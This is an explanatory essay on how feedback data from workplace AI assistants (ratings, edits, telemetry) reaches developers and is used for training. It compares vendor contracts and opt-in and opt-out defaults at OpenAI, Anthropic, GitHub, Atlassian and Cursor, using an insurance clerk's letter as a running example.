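# Who controls the feedback data that workplace AI deployments send back to developers

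## What feedback data is and how it gets from a worker's screen to a training run

Feedback data is any record of people using, judging or correcting a deployed AI system that could help improve the system. The AI assistants now common in offices are built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to requests. When an employee asks an assistant to draft an email, the software around the model can keep the request, the reply, the employee's changes and any rating. Some of these records stay in the employer's account. Others go to the company that makes the software or the company that trained the model, and either may use what it receives to build the next version. People disagree about who should decide on that use: the employer that pays for the software, the company that sells it, the worker whose judgement the record contains, or the workforce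 collectively.

### The clerk's letter

Suppose an insurance clerk handling a claim for a burst pipe asks the AI system in the claims software to draft a letter telling the policyholder that the insurer will pay for the ceiling but not the carpet. The draft is decent except for two sentences. One cites the wrong policy exclusion, and the other is curt to someone whose living room is flooded. The clerk rewrites both, sends the letter and clicks thumbs-up.

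The work is ordinary. *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (Kell, 2025) reported that all 14,000 employees who investigate claims at the American insurer use an AI tool, and that AI helps remove jargon from the 50,000 messages Allstate sends to customers each day.

The insurer employs the clerk and is also the customer, since it buys the service. An application vendor supplies the claims software. The vendor has no model of its own, so it sends each request to a developer, the company that trained the model. Here are the records that the clerk's few minutes of work produce, and where each can end up.

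| Record | What the clerk leaves behind | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The request, the claim details the software added to it, and the draft | Employer, application vendor and developer |
| Explicit feedback (a judgement the user means to give) | The thumbs-up, and a comment if the clerk types one | Application vendor and employer; the developer if one of them passes it on |
| Implicit feedback (a judgement read off behaviour) | The fact that the clerk kept the draft and did not ask for another | Application vendor and employer; the developer if one of them passes it on |
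| Correction | The two new sentences beside the two they replaced | Anyone who has both the draft and the final letter |
| Telemetry (automatic records of use) | Times of opening, editing and sending; buttons used; errors | Application vendor; the developer for calls to its model |
| Metadata (data derived from the content or describing it) | A label such as "claims letter", or a score for how complex the request was | Whoever computes it |

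The developer's place in this chain is weaker than one might expect, because the clerk edits the draft after the model has returned it. The correction pairs a worse answer with a better one and is probably the most instructive record of all, but it is created in the vendor's software rather than the developer's.

Vendors can record that step in detail. In *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud*, Bhonsle (2024) describes a sales agent who asks software from Salesforce, a large vendor of sales and customer-service systems, to write an email. The software removes personal details from the request, though it can make mistakes, then sends the request to a language model and puts the details back into the reply. If the agent accepts the reply, edits it or asks for another, the system records that as implicit feedback and stores any edits in a separate table. All of this is stored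 in the customer's own Salesforce account, and the model's developer may keep none of it. In Salesforce's training course *Follow the Response Journey*, for example, the request is sent to OpenAI under a rule of zero data retention.

The employer, however, can often see a good deal. Microsoft logs what people type into Copilot Chat from a work account and the replies they get, and the employer's IT administrators can search the log. The clerk's superiors may therefore be able to read these requests even if no one trains a model on them.

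### Ratings, edits and stray movements

A thumbs-up tends to be sent along with the conversation it rates. The sample record in AWS's *Accessing and analyzing user collected feedback*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, contains the user's question, the model's answer, the rating, a reason picked from a list, a comment and the time. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, a thumbs-down on its Playground, a page where programmers try out models, can send the company the whole exchange up to that point, including uploaded files, if the organisation has switched feedback on. Anthropic keeps rated exchanges longer than ordinary ones, which is why *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with its model Claude, drew on them. The study warns that people who rate are self-selected and more likely to react to notably good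 or bad answers.

Explicit ratings are also rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers at Google, who sent a coding assistant about 36,000 messages. The developers rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. The researchers then had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up message, and it found satisfaction or annoyance in about 8% of all messages, mostly annoyance. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's labels agreed with theirs 75% of the time. That is accurate enough to find examples worth reviewing, but too unreliable for judging any single reply. For each rating the developers gave, the model labelled about thirteen messages as satisfied or annoyed, which the developers had not offered as feedback.

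Telemetry that nobody thought of as an opinion, such as a log of mouse movements, can become preference data once someone trains a model to interpret it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers as they read answers from language models, and used webcams to track where on the screen they looked. A program that predicted the workers' preferences was right 55% of the time from the text alone and 64% of the time with the mouse and gaze data added. The gain is modest and the group small, and few employers use webcams to track workers' gaze for this purpose.

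The signals can also conflict. The clerk's thumbs-up rates the letter as good, while the edit marks two of its sentences as bad. Someone, probably not the clerk, has to decide which signal counts.

### What a company can do with the records

To run the service, the claims software must use the clerk's request to produce a letter. The vendor or the developer may also scan requests for abuse, such as a batch of letters impersonating a bank. Product staff can measure quality by counting the drafts that clerks send unchanged. A tester who notices the wrong exclusion can turn the claim into a test question and put it to every later version.

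Running the service, catching abuse, measuring quality and building tests do not change the model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers set during training, and logging a request does not change them. Measurements and tests still have an indirect effect, because companies use them to choose which version to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trying a candidate model on a small number of users and comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use before launch.

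Fine-tuning and training on a reward signal change a model's weights. A vendor that writes that it uses feedback to "improve" a product may not mean this kind of training, since the word covers everything from fixing a button to retraining a model. Microsoft wrote in documentation from about 2024 that it could use optional customer feedback to improve Copilot for Microsoft 365, but not to train the underlying language models.

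Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A company could take the clerk's request and the letter as sent, and adjust the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write that letter in response to that request. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is one of three ways to train on an edit. Call the request x, the draft y and the edited version y′. The company can train the model on y′ as a correct answer to x, train it on the comparison that y′ is better than y, or count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn y into y′ and train the model to keep the total low.

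If the clerk was in a hurry and fixed only the worst parts of the letter, treating y′ as a correct answer teaches the model the faults that remain, whereas the comparison assumes only that y′ is better than the draft. A draft that the clerk sends unchanged also produces data, because it has a cost of zero. In tests on two writing tasks, Misra and colleagues got better results by combining the methods than by using any one alone, though their users were simulated.

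Most people can choose between two claims letters, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such choices to create a reward signal, replacing a hand-written reward rule with a learned model of people's preferences, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this method was used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored each one, and an algorithm adjusted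 the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from a simple equation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in its standard form:

P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the clerk's version of the letter scores 3 and the original draft scores 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the reward model predicts that people will choose the clerk's version about 88 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores where the model's predictions differ from the recorded choices.

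If the clerk had typed "shorter, please" instead of editing, the method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) could have used that complaint as feedback. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its first answer before and after the complaint is added to its input. Words that become less likely count as mistakes, and training discourages them.

The requests used to train InstructGPT came largely from people trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI had told them it might train on their data. The judgements came from 40 contractors the company hired. Feedback from work can supply both at once, because a clerk who uses a model makes requests and judges the answers in the ordinary course of the job.

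### From the screen to the new model

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbnb pilot that covered the whole route from a worker's screen to a training run. For each customer, 40 customer-support workers saw two AI-written replies. They marked which reply was better and by how much, noted whether they used it and why, scored the documents behind it, and flagged any document the system should have found. Each worker did this for about 11 cases a day on top of their usual work, and the pilot gathered more than 5,000 cases.

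Human reviewers and a language model then checked these notes against what the workers had sent. A filter removed about a third of the examples meant for the reply-writing model, and Airbnb retrained its models on the rest. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's replies 60% of the time and the old model's 33% of the time. Updates took weeks, down from three months with the company's earlier method. Cursor, a coding tool, updates much faster, turning users' reactions into a new version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

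A worker's own words may not appear in the data used for training. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant that NVIDIA, the chip maker, runs for more than 30,000 employees. Over three months, the team collected 495 thumbs-down ratings on it and looked for the causes. In 26 cases the system had sent the question to the wrong place. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the part that handles public holidays. The system also made mistakes when it reworded questions. To fix these, the team reviewed failed questions by hand, generated a set of synthetic examples from them, expanded it to 5,000, and used it for training and testing. An employee whose complaint helped produce that set might not find their own question in it.

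Airbnb and NVIDIA each fill several roles in the chain, so the data didn't have far to go. In the clerk's case, it would have to go from the insurer to the vendor and then to the developer, and someone would have to allow each transfer.

### Four powers

Control over this data consists of several powers, and one party can have some of them without the rest. These are the powers to permit a use before it starts, to stop a use or withdraw from it later, to find out who received a record and what they did with it, and to share in the benefit. Stopping or withdrawing is easy enough when the record is a row in a database, but much harder once training has changed a model's weights.

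*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) explored a similar list for creative workers, the "3 Cs" of consent, credit and compensation, in interviews with 20 artists, writers and programmers. Consent and compensation carry over to the clerk without much trouble, but credit doesn't, because nobody writes a claims letter to be remembered for it. Stopping and finding out should be separate items on the clerk's list because an office produces feedback all day, mostly unnoticed, and agreeing once at the start settles little about what happens afterwards.

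Under OpenAI's data-sharing scheme for programmers, only an owner of the organisation's account can switch sharing on or off, and some organisations get a daily allowance of free use in return. The scheme gives the person who typed the requests no say over sharing and no reward. European data-protection law, by contrast, gives people rights to information about the use of their personal data, to a copy of it and, in some circumstances, to object to its use. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company cannot refuse an objection merely because removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult. These rights help people find out how their data is used and sometimes stop that use, but they do not entitle anyone to payment.

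There are four competing views on who should hold these powers. Employers argue that their contract with the vendor should decide, because they buy the service and answer for the information in it. Vendors that train on usage data by default, as GitHub does with individual users of its coding assistant, hold that they may do so until someone objects. A third view is that each worker should have rights over their personal data, whatever the employer and the vendor have agreed. The fourth is that workers should settle the terms collectively, because, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues, individual workers seldom have the expertise or bargaining power to challenge a complex system.

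## The view that the employer decides, by contract

Employers argue that whoever holds the information and answers for its misuse should decide where it goes. The file on the burst pipe, for example, holds a policyholder's address, photographs of a ruined ceiling and the insurer's reasons for refusing to pay for the carpet, none of which belongs to the clerk. If a developer trained a model on the file and the model later reproduced part of it for a stranger, the policyholder would complain to the insurer, and a regulator probably would too.

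Supporters of this view also make a practical argument. An insurer with thousands of clerks can't promise its policyholders confidentiality if each clerk may decide whether to share files with a software company, because one willing clerk is enough to break the promise. The insurer is better placed than a clerk to bargain with suppliers, because it has lawyers to read the contracts and can take its budget elsewhere. A contract that bars a supplier from training on the insurer's data also protects the clerk, whose writing is part of that data.

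The large suppliers have accepted this argument as a starting point. Their contracts with organisations rule out training on customer data unless the customer agrees. On its enterprise privacy page, OpenAI (2026) tells business customers "You own and control your data" and promises not to train on it by default. Anthropic's *Data usage* sets the same default for Claude Code, its programming tool. In 2025, Microsoft ruled out training its foundation models on what people type into 365 Copilot, and Google's cloud terms required a customer's permission or instruction before Google trained a model on that customer's data.

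Anthropic's rule for Claude Code covers "generative models", so it could still allow training other kinds, such as a filter that detects abuse, but Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* rules out training "our models" without limiting the term to generative ones. These promises cover only accounts the employer buys. A programmer who uses Claude Code for work from a personal account comes under Anthropic's consumer terms, and the programmer's own privacy setting then determines whether Anthropic may train on the data.

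### The clauses

OpenAI's Services Agreement governs ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Business and the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI first issued the agreement in May 2025, and an updated version took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' terms, found the January version still in place on 21 October 2026.

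Clause 4.2 allows OpenAI to use customer content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not "to develop or improve the Services, unless Customer explicitly agrees". The vague word "improve" benefits the customer here, because it makes the ban wider than a ban on training. However, customer content means inputs and outputs. The definition does not mention telemetry, and ratings and comments fall under a separate, much looser clause. ConductAtlas' *No Use of Customer Content for Training* shows that the wording of 4.2 did not change between the two versions.

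The exception at the end is newer than the rest. In *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user compares the new terms with the previous ones, which banned the use of customer content for improvement without exception. OpenAI had been offering free usage in return for shared data since December 2024, so the new wording probably brought the contract into line with that scheme. The user welcomed the change as a gain for privacy. It may be one for the customer, but it weakened the clerk's position, because the employer can now waive a ban that used to apply whatever the employer wanted.

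Clause 3.2 requires the customer to obtain from end users, a term that includes employees, "any consents necessary" to let administrators do what the agreement describes and to let OpenAI deliver the service. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to open, share and remove what employees type, and to see logs of their use.

Training is not one of the two purposes, unless one reads "deliver the Services" very broadly. The clause makes the insurer responsible for obtaining any "necessary" consent, but it gives the clerk no right to be asked. If the law where the clerk works requires no consent, the insurer can satisfy the clause without asking anybody.

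Clause 4.3 goes further by having the customer warrant that it has "all rights, licenses, and permissions required" to provide the input. A warranty is a promise that a fact is true, and the customer is liable if it is false. A data-processing addendum from OpenAI (2025) contains a parallel warranty for personal data, covering notices as well as consents. OpenAI has a decent reason for this arrangement, since the insurer can check the clerk's employment contract and what staff were told, and OpenAI can't. But neither document requires the customer to show OpenAI any evidence, so a false assurance may go unnoticed until someone complains.

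The clerk would have trouble complaining to OpenAI. Clause 16.10 rules out rights for anyone but the two companies, so the clerk can't use the agreement to enforce the promise about training. If the clerk writes to ask what personal data OpenAI holds, OpenAI may redirect the request to the employer, and under the addendum it will not answer without the employer's written authorisation. Once a year, the employer can inspect OpenAI's handling of personal data at the employer's own expense. The contract gives the employer the power to permit a use, stop it, find out about it and share in the benefit.

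### Bargaining and leaving

The contract's terms support the argument from liability. The customer must compensate OpenAI, without any cap, for third-party claims over customer content. If OpenAI broke its promise in 4.2, it would owe at most what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, unless it acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Deliberately training on the data would presumably count as wilful misconduct. Because the customer carries this much of the risk, it has a fair claim to decide how much risk to take.

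The argument from bargaining power applies more to some customers than to others. The US government got a noticeably better contract. In the version its procurement agency approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI also promises not to use customer content to train any models "or otherwise for commercial advantage" without explicit agreement, except to fine-tune models for the customer's own benefit. The government does not have to indemnify OpenAI, and no material change takes effect until both sides sign it.

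The negotiation left clauses 3.2 and 4.3 unchanged. An addendum protects government employees from being personally bound by the agreement, but none of the changes gives them a say over the data. The government negotiated for its own interests, as one would expect of a customer, and its employees benefited only where their interests matched.

Smaller customers take the standard terms. OpenAI can change these by posting a new version on its website, with at least thirty days' notice if it judges that the change materially affects the customer. Anyone who keeps using the service accepts the change. Customers who signed an order form before hearing of the change keep their old terms for that order, with some exceptions, but those who bought through an automated web page do not.

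Leaving is harder than the employer's argument suggests. A customer that dislikes an update may stop using the service, but it can terminate under section 11 only if the other side has failed to fix a serious breach, gone out of business or entered insolvency proceedings. Fees are generally non-refundable. If the insurer committed to a minimum spend, it may still owe the money after its clerks have moved to another tool.

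Clause 3.3 creates a further obstacle, because the customer owns the model's output but may not use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. If the insurer had kept two years of drafts with its clerks' corrections, it could use the pairs to fine-tune a model through OpenAI's own service, but using them to build a rival letter-writing model would risk a breach. Its workers' most instructive records are therefore worth most to the insurer if it stays with OpenAI. A large company can still leave eventually, and OpenAI promises to delete customer content within thirty days of termination, with limited exceptions. But the threat to leave is a weak check on any single change in the terms.

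### Who says yes

To share a customer's data with OpenAI for training, the customer's account owner must turn on sharing and confirm that the organisation has "the appropriate permissions". OpenAI also asks on its help page that the organisation leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary, which is hard to do in ordinary office work. Almost everything in a claims file is confidential, so an insurer that followed the advice could share very little apart from test projects with invented cases. OpenAI lets owners limit sharing to selected projects like these.

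An administrator with authority to enter into agreements for an organisation can enrol it in Anthropic's Development Partner Program. Once the administrator clicks "Join", Anthropic may train on every member's Claude Code sessions.

| | OpenAI: sharing inputs and outputs | Anthropic: Development Partner Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | An owner of the organisation's account | An administrator authorised to make agreements |
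| What the developer receives | API traffic from all projects or selected ones | Claude Code sessions through Anthropic's own API |
| Notice to members | The help page mentions none | All members learn that the organisation has enrolled |
| Payment | Free daily usage for eligible organisations | The programme page mentions none |
| Leaving | At any time | At any time, but Anthropic stores earlier data for up to two years |

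Anthropic's notice makes a difference because a programmer who knows about the programme can object to the administrator, raise it in a team meeting or stop pasting certain things into the tool. But the programmer can't stay out while colleagues take part, because the setting applies to everyone. Enrolment also means Anthropic can keep records for longer. It normally keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days, but it can keep sessions collected through the programme for up to two years. If the programmer persuades the administrator to leave the programme, new sessions stop going into it, but Anthropic can still keep the earlier ones for that long.

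In the clerk's case, the person who agrees to share data may not work for the employer. If the claims software runs on an OpenAI model, the software vendor is the customer under the Services Agreement, and the clerk is an end user because the clerk uses the vendor's application. The vendor's account owner therefore controls the data-sharing switch, and the vendor warrants that it has the rights to the clerk's input. Any free usage reduces the vendor's bill.

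The insurer, like the clerk, is then not a party to the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's promise that "you" control your data is made to whoever holds the account. A careful insurer will protect itself by forbidding the vendor to opt in, but that protection comes from the insurer's contract with the vendor.

### What a yes is worth

Organisations that agree to share their API traffic with OpenAI may qualify for free tokens in exchange. Tokens are the fragments of words by which suppliers measure and bill model use. The offer covers up to 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of that for accounts in the two lowest usage tiers.

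The value depends on the ratio of input to output tokens, because output tokens cost more. The figures below assume four input tokens for each output token, which is plausible for a clerk who attaches a long file and gets back a short letter. They use OpenAI's list prices for the newest models in the offer.

| Free daily allowance | List price per million tokens (input / output) | Value per day |
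|---|---|---|
| 1 million on GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $7.20 |
| 10 million on GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $40.00 |
| 10 million on GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $4.00 |

Terra and Luna share one allowance, so an organisation that used Sol and Terra to the limit would save $47.20 a day, or about $17,000 a year if it did so every day. With Luna instead of Terra, it would save about $4,100 a year. OpenAI guaranteed Sol's promotional price only until 21 November 2026. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026) gives the earlier price as $5 and $30, which would bring the first row to $10.

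These figures probably overstate what a customer gains. In September 2026, OpenAI's list of eligible models stopped at GPT-5.6, and newer models can be cheaper. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, or $3.60 per million tokens in the same mix. A company that would otherwise have bought GPT-6 Sol saves only that amount by using a free older model.

OpenAI fixes the allowance in tokens, so its value in money also falls whenever prices do. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6* announced a price cut that reduced the value of ten million tokens on Luna from $20 a day to $4, while customers went on sharing the same amount of data.

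If one claims letter takes 2,000 tokens, including the file, the full allowance covers 5,500 letters a day. Even at the higher figure of $47.20, the payment is less than a cent a letter. OpenAI receives all the traffic from a project where sharing is on, including traffic above the allowance, for which it charges the normal price. Within a tier, an organisation with 2,000 people using its software gets the same allowance as one with 20. OpenAI does not offer this kind of sharing to Enterprise customers, so the offer mainly concerns smaller companies and software makers.

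The saving comes off the employer's bill, though the employer could pass some of it on to the workers whose requests produced it.

The scheme is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's data-processing addendum. Where American privacy laws apply, OpenAI agrees not to give the customer money or "other valuable consideration" in exchange for personal data that it processes for the customer. Both parties also declare that the customer has not sold such data. Yet free tokens are valuable, and workplace traffic usually contains personal data such as names. OpenAI could answer that it gives the tokens for traffic in general and asks customers to leave sensitive material out. It could also answer that the addendum covers only data processed to provide the service, which excludes data shared for training. The second answer seems better, but it would also leave the shared data without the addendum's other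 protections.

### The clerk did not sign

The obvious objection is that the clerk is not a party to the contract. The insurer agrees on the clerk's behalf, promises that the clerk has consented wherever the law requires it, and keeps whatever the supplier gives in return.

Employers can reasonably reply that they decide about their employees' work all the time. Under American copyright law, the employer counts as the author of what an employee writes within the scope of the job. The insurer may turn the clerk's letter into a template, put it in a training manual or sell it along with the rest of the business, all without the clerk's permission. It has always been free to collect its best clerk's letters in a binder and tell trainees to copy them. The employer may argue that if the binder was acceptable, using the clerk's work to train a model is too.

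I think most people would find little wrong with this reply as it applies to the letter itself, which the clerk was hired to produce. But employers need it to cover more than the letter. A record of how long the clerk hesitated over a sentence, which drafts the clerk rejected and what the clerk typed in irritation is closer to an observation of the clerk at work. Owning the letter does not give an employer grounds for making such observations, though the employer may have other good grounds.

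The binder also stays in the building, while a model that has learned from the insurer's clerks can write letters for any other insurer that pays for it, including those where the clerks might look for their next job. The law in many countries lets departing employees take their general skill with them, but not the employer's secrets. Knowing how to refuse a claim without sounding curt is surely part of that skill. The insurer has paid the clerks to use it, but it is far from clear that their wages also bought the right to license it to a software company.

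Most of the employer's reasons support a right to refuse. Confidentiality, liability and the need for a single answer across thousands of staff are reasons to stop a clerk from sending the burst-pipe file to a developer against the insurer's wishes, but they are much weaker reasons to let the insurer send it against the clerk's. An arrangement could respect both parties' wishes by letting the insurer forbid training on its own but requiring the clerks' agreement before it allowed any. Neither OpenAI's opt-in nor Anthropic's works that way.

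## The view that vendors may learn from use unless someone objects

Some vendors announce that they will learn from how people use their software, provide a setting to opt out, and treat everyone who doesn't change the setting as having agreed.

The best argument for this is that real work contains problems nobody thinks to simulate. A tester paid to invent insurance claims will probably invent tidy ones. Atlassian, the Australian company behind the task tracker Jira and the document-sharing tool Confluence, gives the example of someone asking its AI assistant, Rovo, what "ML" stands for. The answer may be machine learning in a software firm and maximum load in a factory. Atlassian hopes to tell the two apart by learning how its customers work, as it explains in *What types of data does my organization contribute?*

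GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, says the same about Copilot, its coding assistant. Its product chief, Mario Rodriguez, wrote that the future of AI-assisted programming "depends on real-world interaction data from developers like you". GitHub built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-written code samples, then added records of Microsoft employees at work, after which users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages.

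Vendors also argue that everyone gains. If a clerk at one insurer corrects a wrong policy exclusion, clerks at every other insurer with the same software may get a better draft, so each customer benefits from far more corrections than it supplies. But a customer that supplies nothing gets the same improved product, so if vendors had to ask first, many customers would presumably ignore the question and wait for others to contribute. Collecting data by default brings in people who don't much care, while still letting those who object opt out. Atlassian adds that it removes names and email addresses and combines records before learning from them, though whether that is enough is a separate question.

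### GitHub and the individual programmer

On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, the plans for organisations, are exempt. By November the default also covered the Max plan, according to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*.

Interaction data includes what people type, the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around their cursor, file names, how they move around a project, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub therefore gets corrections as well as content. It doesn't train on private code that is only stored, but if a programmer uses Copilot while working on that code, the parts Copilot processes can go into training.

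GitHub says in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it may share this data with Microsoft and its other affiliates for the same purpose, but not with outside model developers for their own training. In Britain and the European Economic Area, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires no consent but lets people object.

Anyone who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement stayed opted out. Opting out takes only a visit to the settings page, and people who do it keep all of Copilot's features. But an opt-out applies only from the day someone makes it, and GitHub's terms contain no promise to retrain models already trained on earlier sessions. People who suggest improvements to a test version of a GitHub feature have even less control, because they grant GitHub an "irrevocable and perpetual" licence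 to use what they suggest.

GitHub lets individual programmers refuse to share data for training without asking a manager, while OpenAI's data-sharing scheme reserves that choice for the account owner. But under GitHub's arrangement, an employee who does nothing could let an employer's code be used for training, as with personal Claude Code accounts.

GitHub addresses this in its FAQ by promising to exclude the interaction data of any account that belongs to a paid organisation or collaborates with one. A programmer who blogs as davep (2026) wonders how GitHub will manage this in practice. The promise may not help a company that has no paid GitHub organisation and whose staff use their own accounts.

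Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal plans on the university's code unless they first turn training off and get written approval.

Microsoft employees supplied the first interaction data, and GitHub planned to add data from its own staff. Rodriguez's announcement explains how outside users can opt out, but it doesn't mention whether these employees could.

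### Atlassian's two kinds of data

Atlassian used to learn from a customer's data only to improve that customer's service. Since 17 August 2026, it has also used the data to improve its products for everyone. The company began giving administrators the new settings on 16 April and finished on 19 May, which left them 90 days to decide, according to its *Data practices built for responsible AI*.

The policy divides data into two kinds. "In-app data" is what people write, such as Confluence pages and the titles, descriptions and comments in Jira. "Metadata" is what Atlassian derives from that writing or from people's use of its tools. In Atlassian's example, an employee creates a Jira task that reads "Fix login error on iOS after the latest mobile update" and gives it three story points, a team's estimate of the effort involved. The task's text is in-app data and the number of story points is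 metadata.

Metadata also includes readability scores for Confluence pages, labels such as "sales work item", and what Atlassian calls common patterns, which are words and topics that recur across many customers' searches, custom settings and conversations with Rovo. If the insurance clerk and enough people elsewhere typed "shorter, please" to Rovo, the phrase could become a common pattern. The default depends on the organisation's highest plan, according to Atlassian's *Data contribution settings*.

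| Highest active plan | Metadata | In-app data |
|---|---|---|
| Free | On; the customer cannot turn it off | On; an administrator can turn it off |
| Standard | On; the customer cannot turn it off | On; an administrator can turn it off |
| Premium | On; the customer cannot turn it off | Off; an administrator can turn it on |
| Enterprise | On; an administrator can turn it off | Off; an administrator can turn it on |

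The scheme does not cover some organisations, such as government bodies, certain financial firms, and customers with special arrangements under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. It does cover state schools and universities.

The Stack's headline, *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users*, is therefore only partly right. Every customer, even on the free plan, can keep its written content out of training, but only Enterprise customers can also keep their metadata out. If a customer opts out where it can, or deletes an app, Atlassian promises the following in *Understand data contribution*.

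| What Atlassian holds | What it promises |
|---|---|
| In-app data | Removal within 30 days from the datasets it uses to improve products for all customers |
| Content attributes (the scores, labels and numbers) | Removal from those datasets within 90 days |
| Common patterns and other combined data no longer linked to one customer | No removal on opting out; Atlassian may keep them for up to seven years |
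| Models it trained on the customer's data | Retraining, with no stated deadline |

Atlassian's promise to retrain goes well beyond anything in GitHub's terms, but it has no deadline, so customers can't easily tell whether Atlassian is late. Under the seven-year rule, a phrase from the clerk's conversation could also remain after the opt-out and after the clerk has left the job.

Administrators have to keep checking their data settings even after they've made a decision. When a customer adds an app, Atlassian waits 30 days before using the app's data. When someone creates a new space within an existing app, Atlassian can use the space's data immediately, subject to the existing settings. If an Enterprise customer moves to a cheaper plan, Atlassian turns metadata back on after giving 30 days' notice.

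The policy covers much more than programming. It includes Jira Service Management, which runs help desks where staff answer requests from customers and colleagues. When a help desk agent rewrites an unhelpful answer and posts it as a comment, the better version becomes part of the in-app data. On a Free or Standard plan, Atlassian may use that version to improve products for other companies unless an administrator has switched this off. The agent can't change the setting because only administrators can open it.

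### Cursor under a new owner

The coding tool Cursor offers this choice through a single setting, Privacy Mode. With the setting on, Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* that it will not train on customers' data and that its model suppliers will neither store the data nor train on it, with an exception for conversations that trigger abuse detectors. With the setting off, Cursor may store code, prompts and "editor actions" and use them to train its models, according to a clause ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026. Editor actions presumably include most of the implicit feedback a programmer gives, such as undoing a suggestion.

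SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). At the beginning of December, SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that the product was also rebuilt.

The promise to people with Privacy Mode on still seems to apply after the purchase. An August answer in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, a thread on Cursor's forum, confirms that the setting also covers Grok Bot, another of the group's AI products. The answer also rules out training by Cursor or any model provider, including xAI, SpaceX's AI business. In a team, the team's setting applies to every member. On 1 October, Cursor's privacy policy still had a clause that ConductAtlas files under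 "Inputs Not Used for Model Training".

Around the same date, Cursor also removed a statement that it did not "sell" or "share" personal data in certain ways, as ConductAtlas noted. Users can no longer hold Cursor to that assurance, though its removal does not prove that Cursor has started selling personal data.

SpaceX's AI business already had a coding tool called Grok Build. In July 2026, a security researcher found that it was uploading far more of customers' code than it needed (Axios, *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, 2026). One user, quoted by Willison (2026), ran it in a home directory and saw it upload a password database, private documents, photos and videos.

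The company stopped the uploads and promised to delete everything it had received. It said that it had kept data by default during the early test period, except for customers whose contracts ruled out retention, and that it had respected the choice of anyone who disabled uploading. If that is entirely true, the opt-out worked as designed, but it still did nothing for people who did not know the tool was copying their files, because people can refuse only what they know about.

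A default can also stay in place after the company that set it changes hands. A programmer who left Privacy Mode off when Cursor was an independent firm may never have considered whether SpaceX should learn from the same keystrokes. GitHub's terms allow for such a transfer by letting GitHub assign the agreement to anyone, "with or without your consent", while users need GitHub's consent to assign their side.

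OpenAI did reconsider. It had more leverage than any programmer, as well as a contract with a notice period and someone whose job was to read it. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI sells a rival coding tool, so it also had a commercial interest in the decision.

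### What silence shows

People who object to a default often leave it in place, but the argument for opting out depends on their changing it. Far more employees save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to fill in a form, although the pension is the same. A data setting is less interesting than a pension, and changing it benefits the person less, so there is little reason to think it would work differently.

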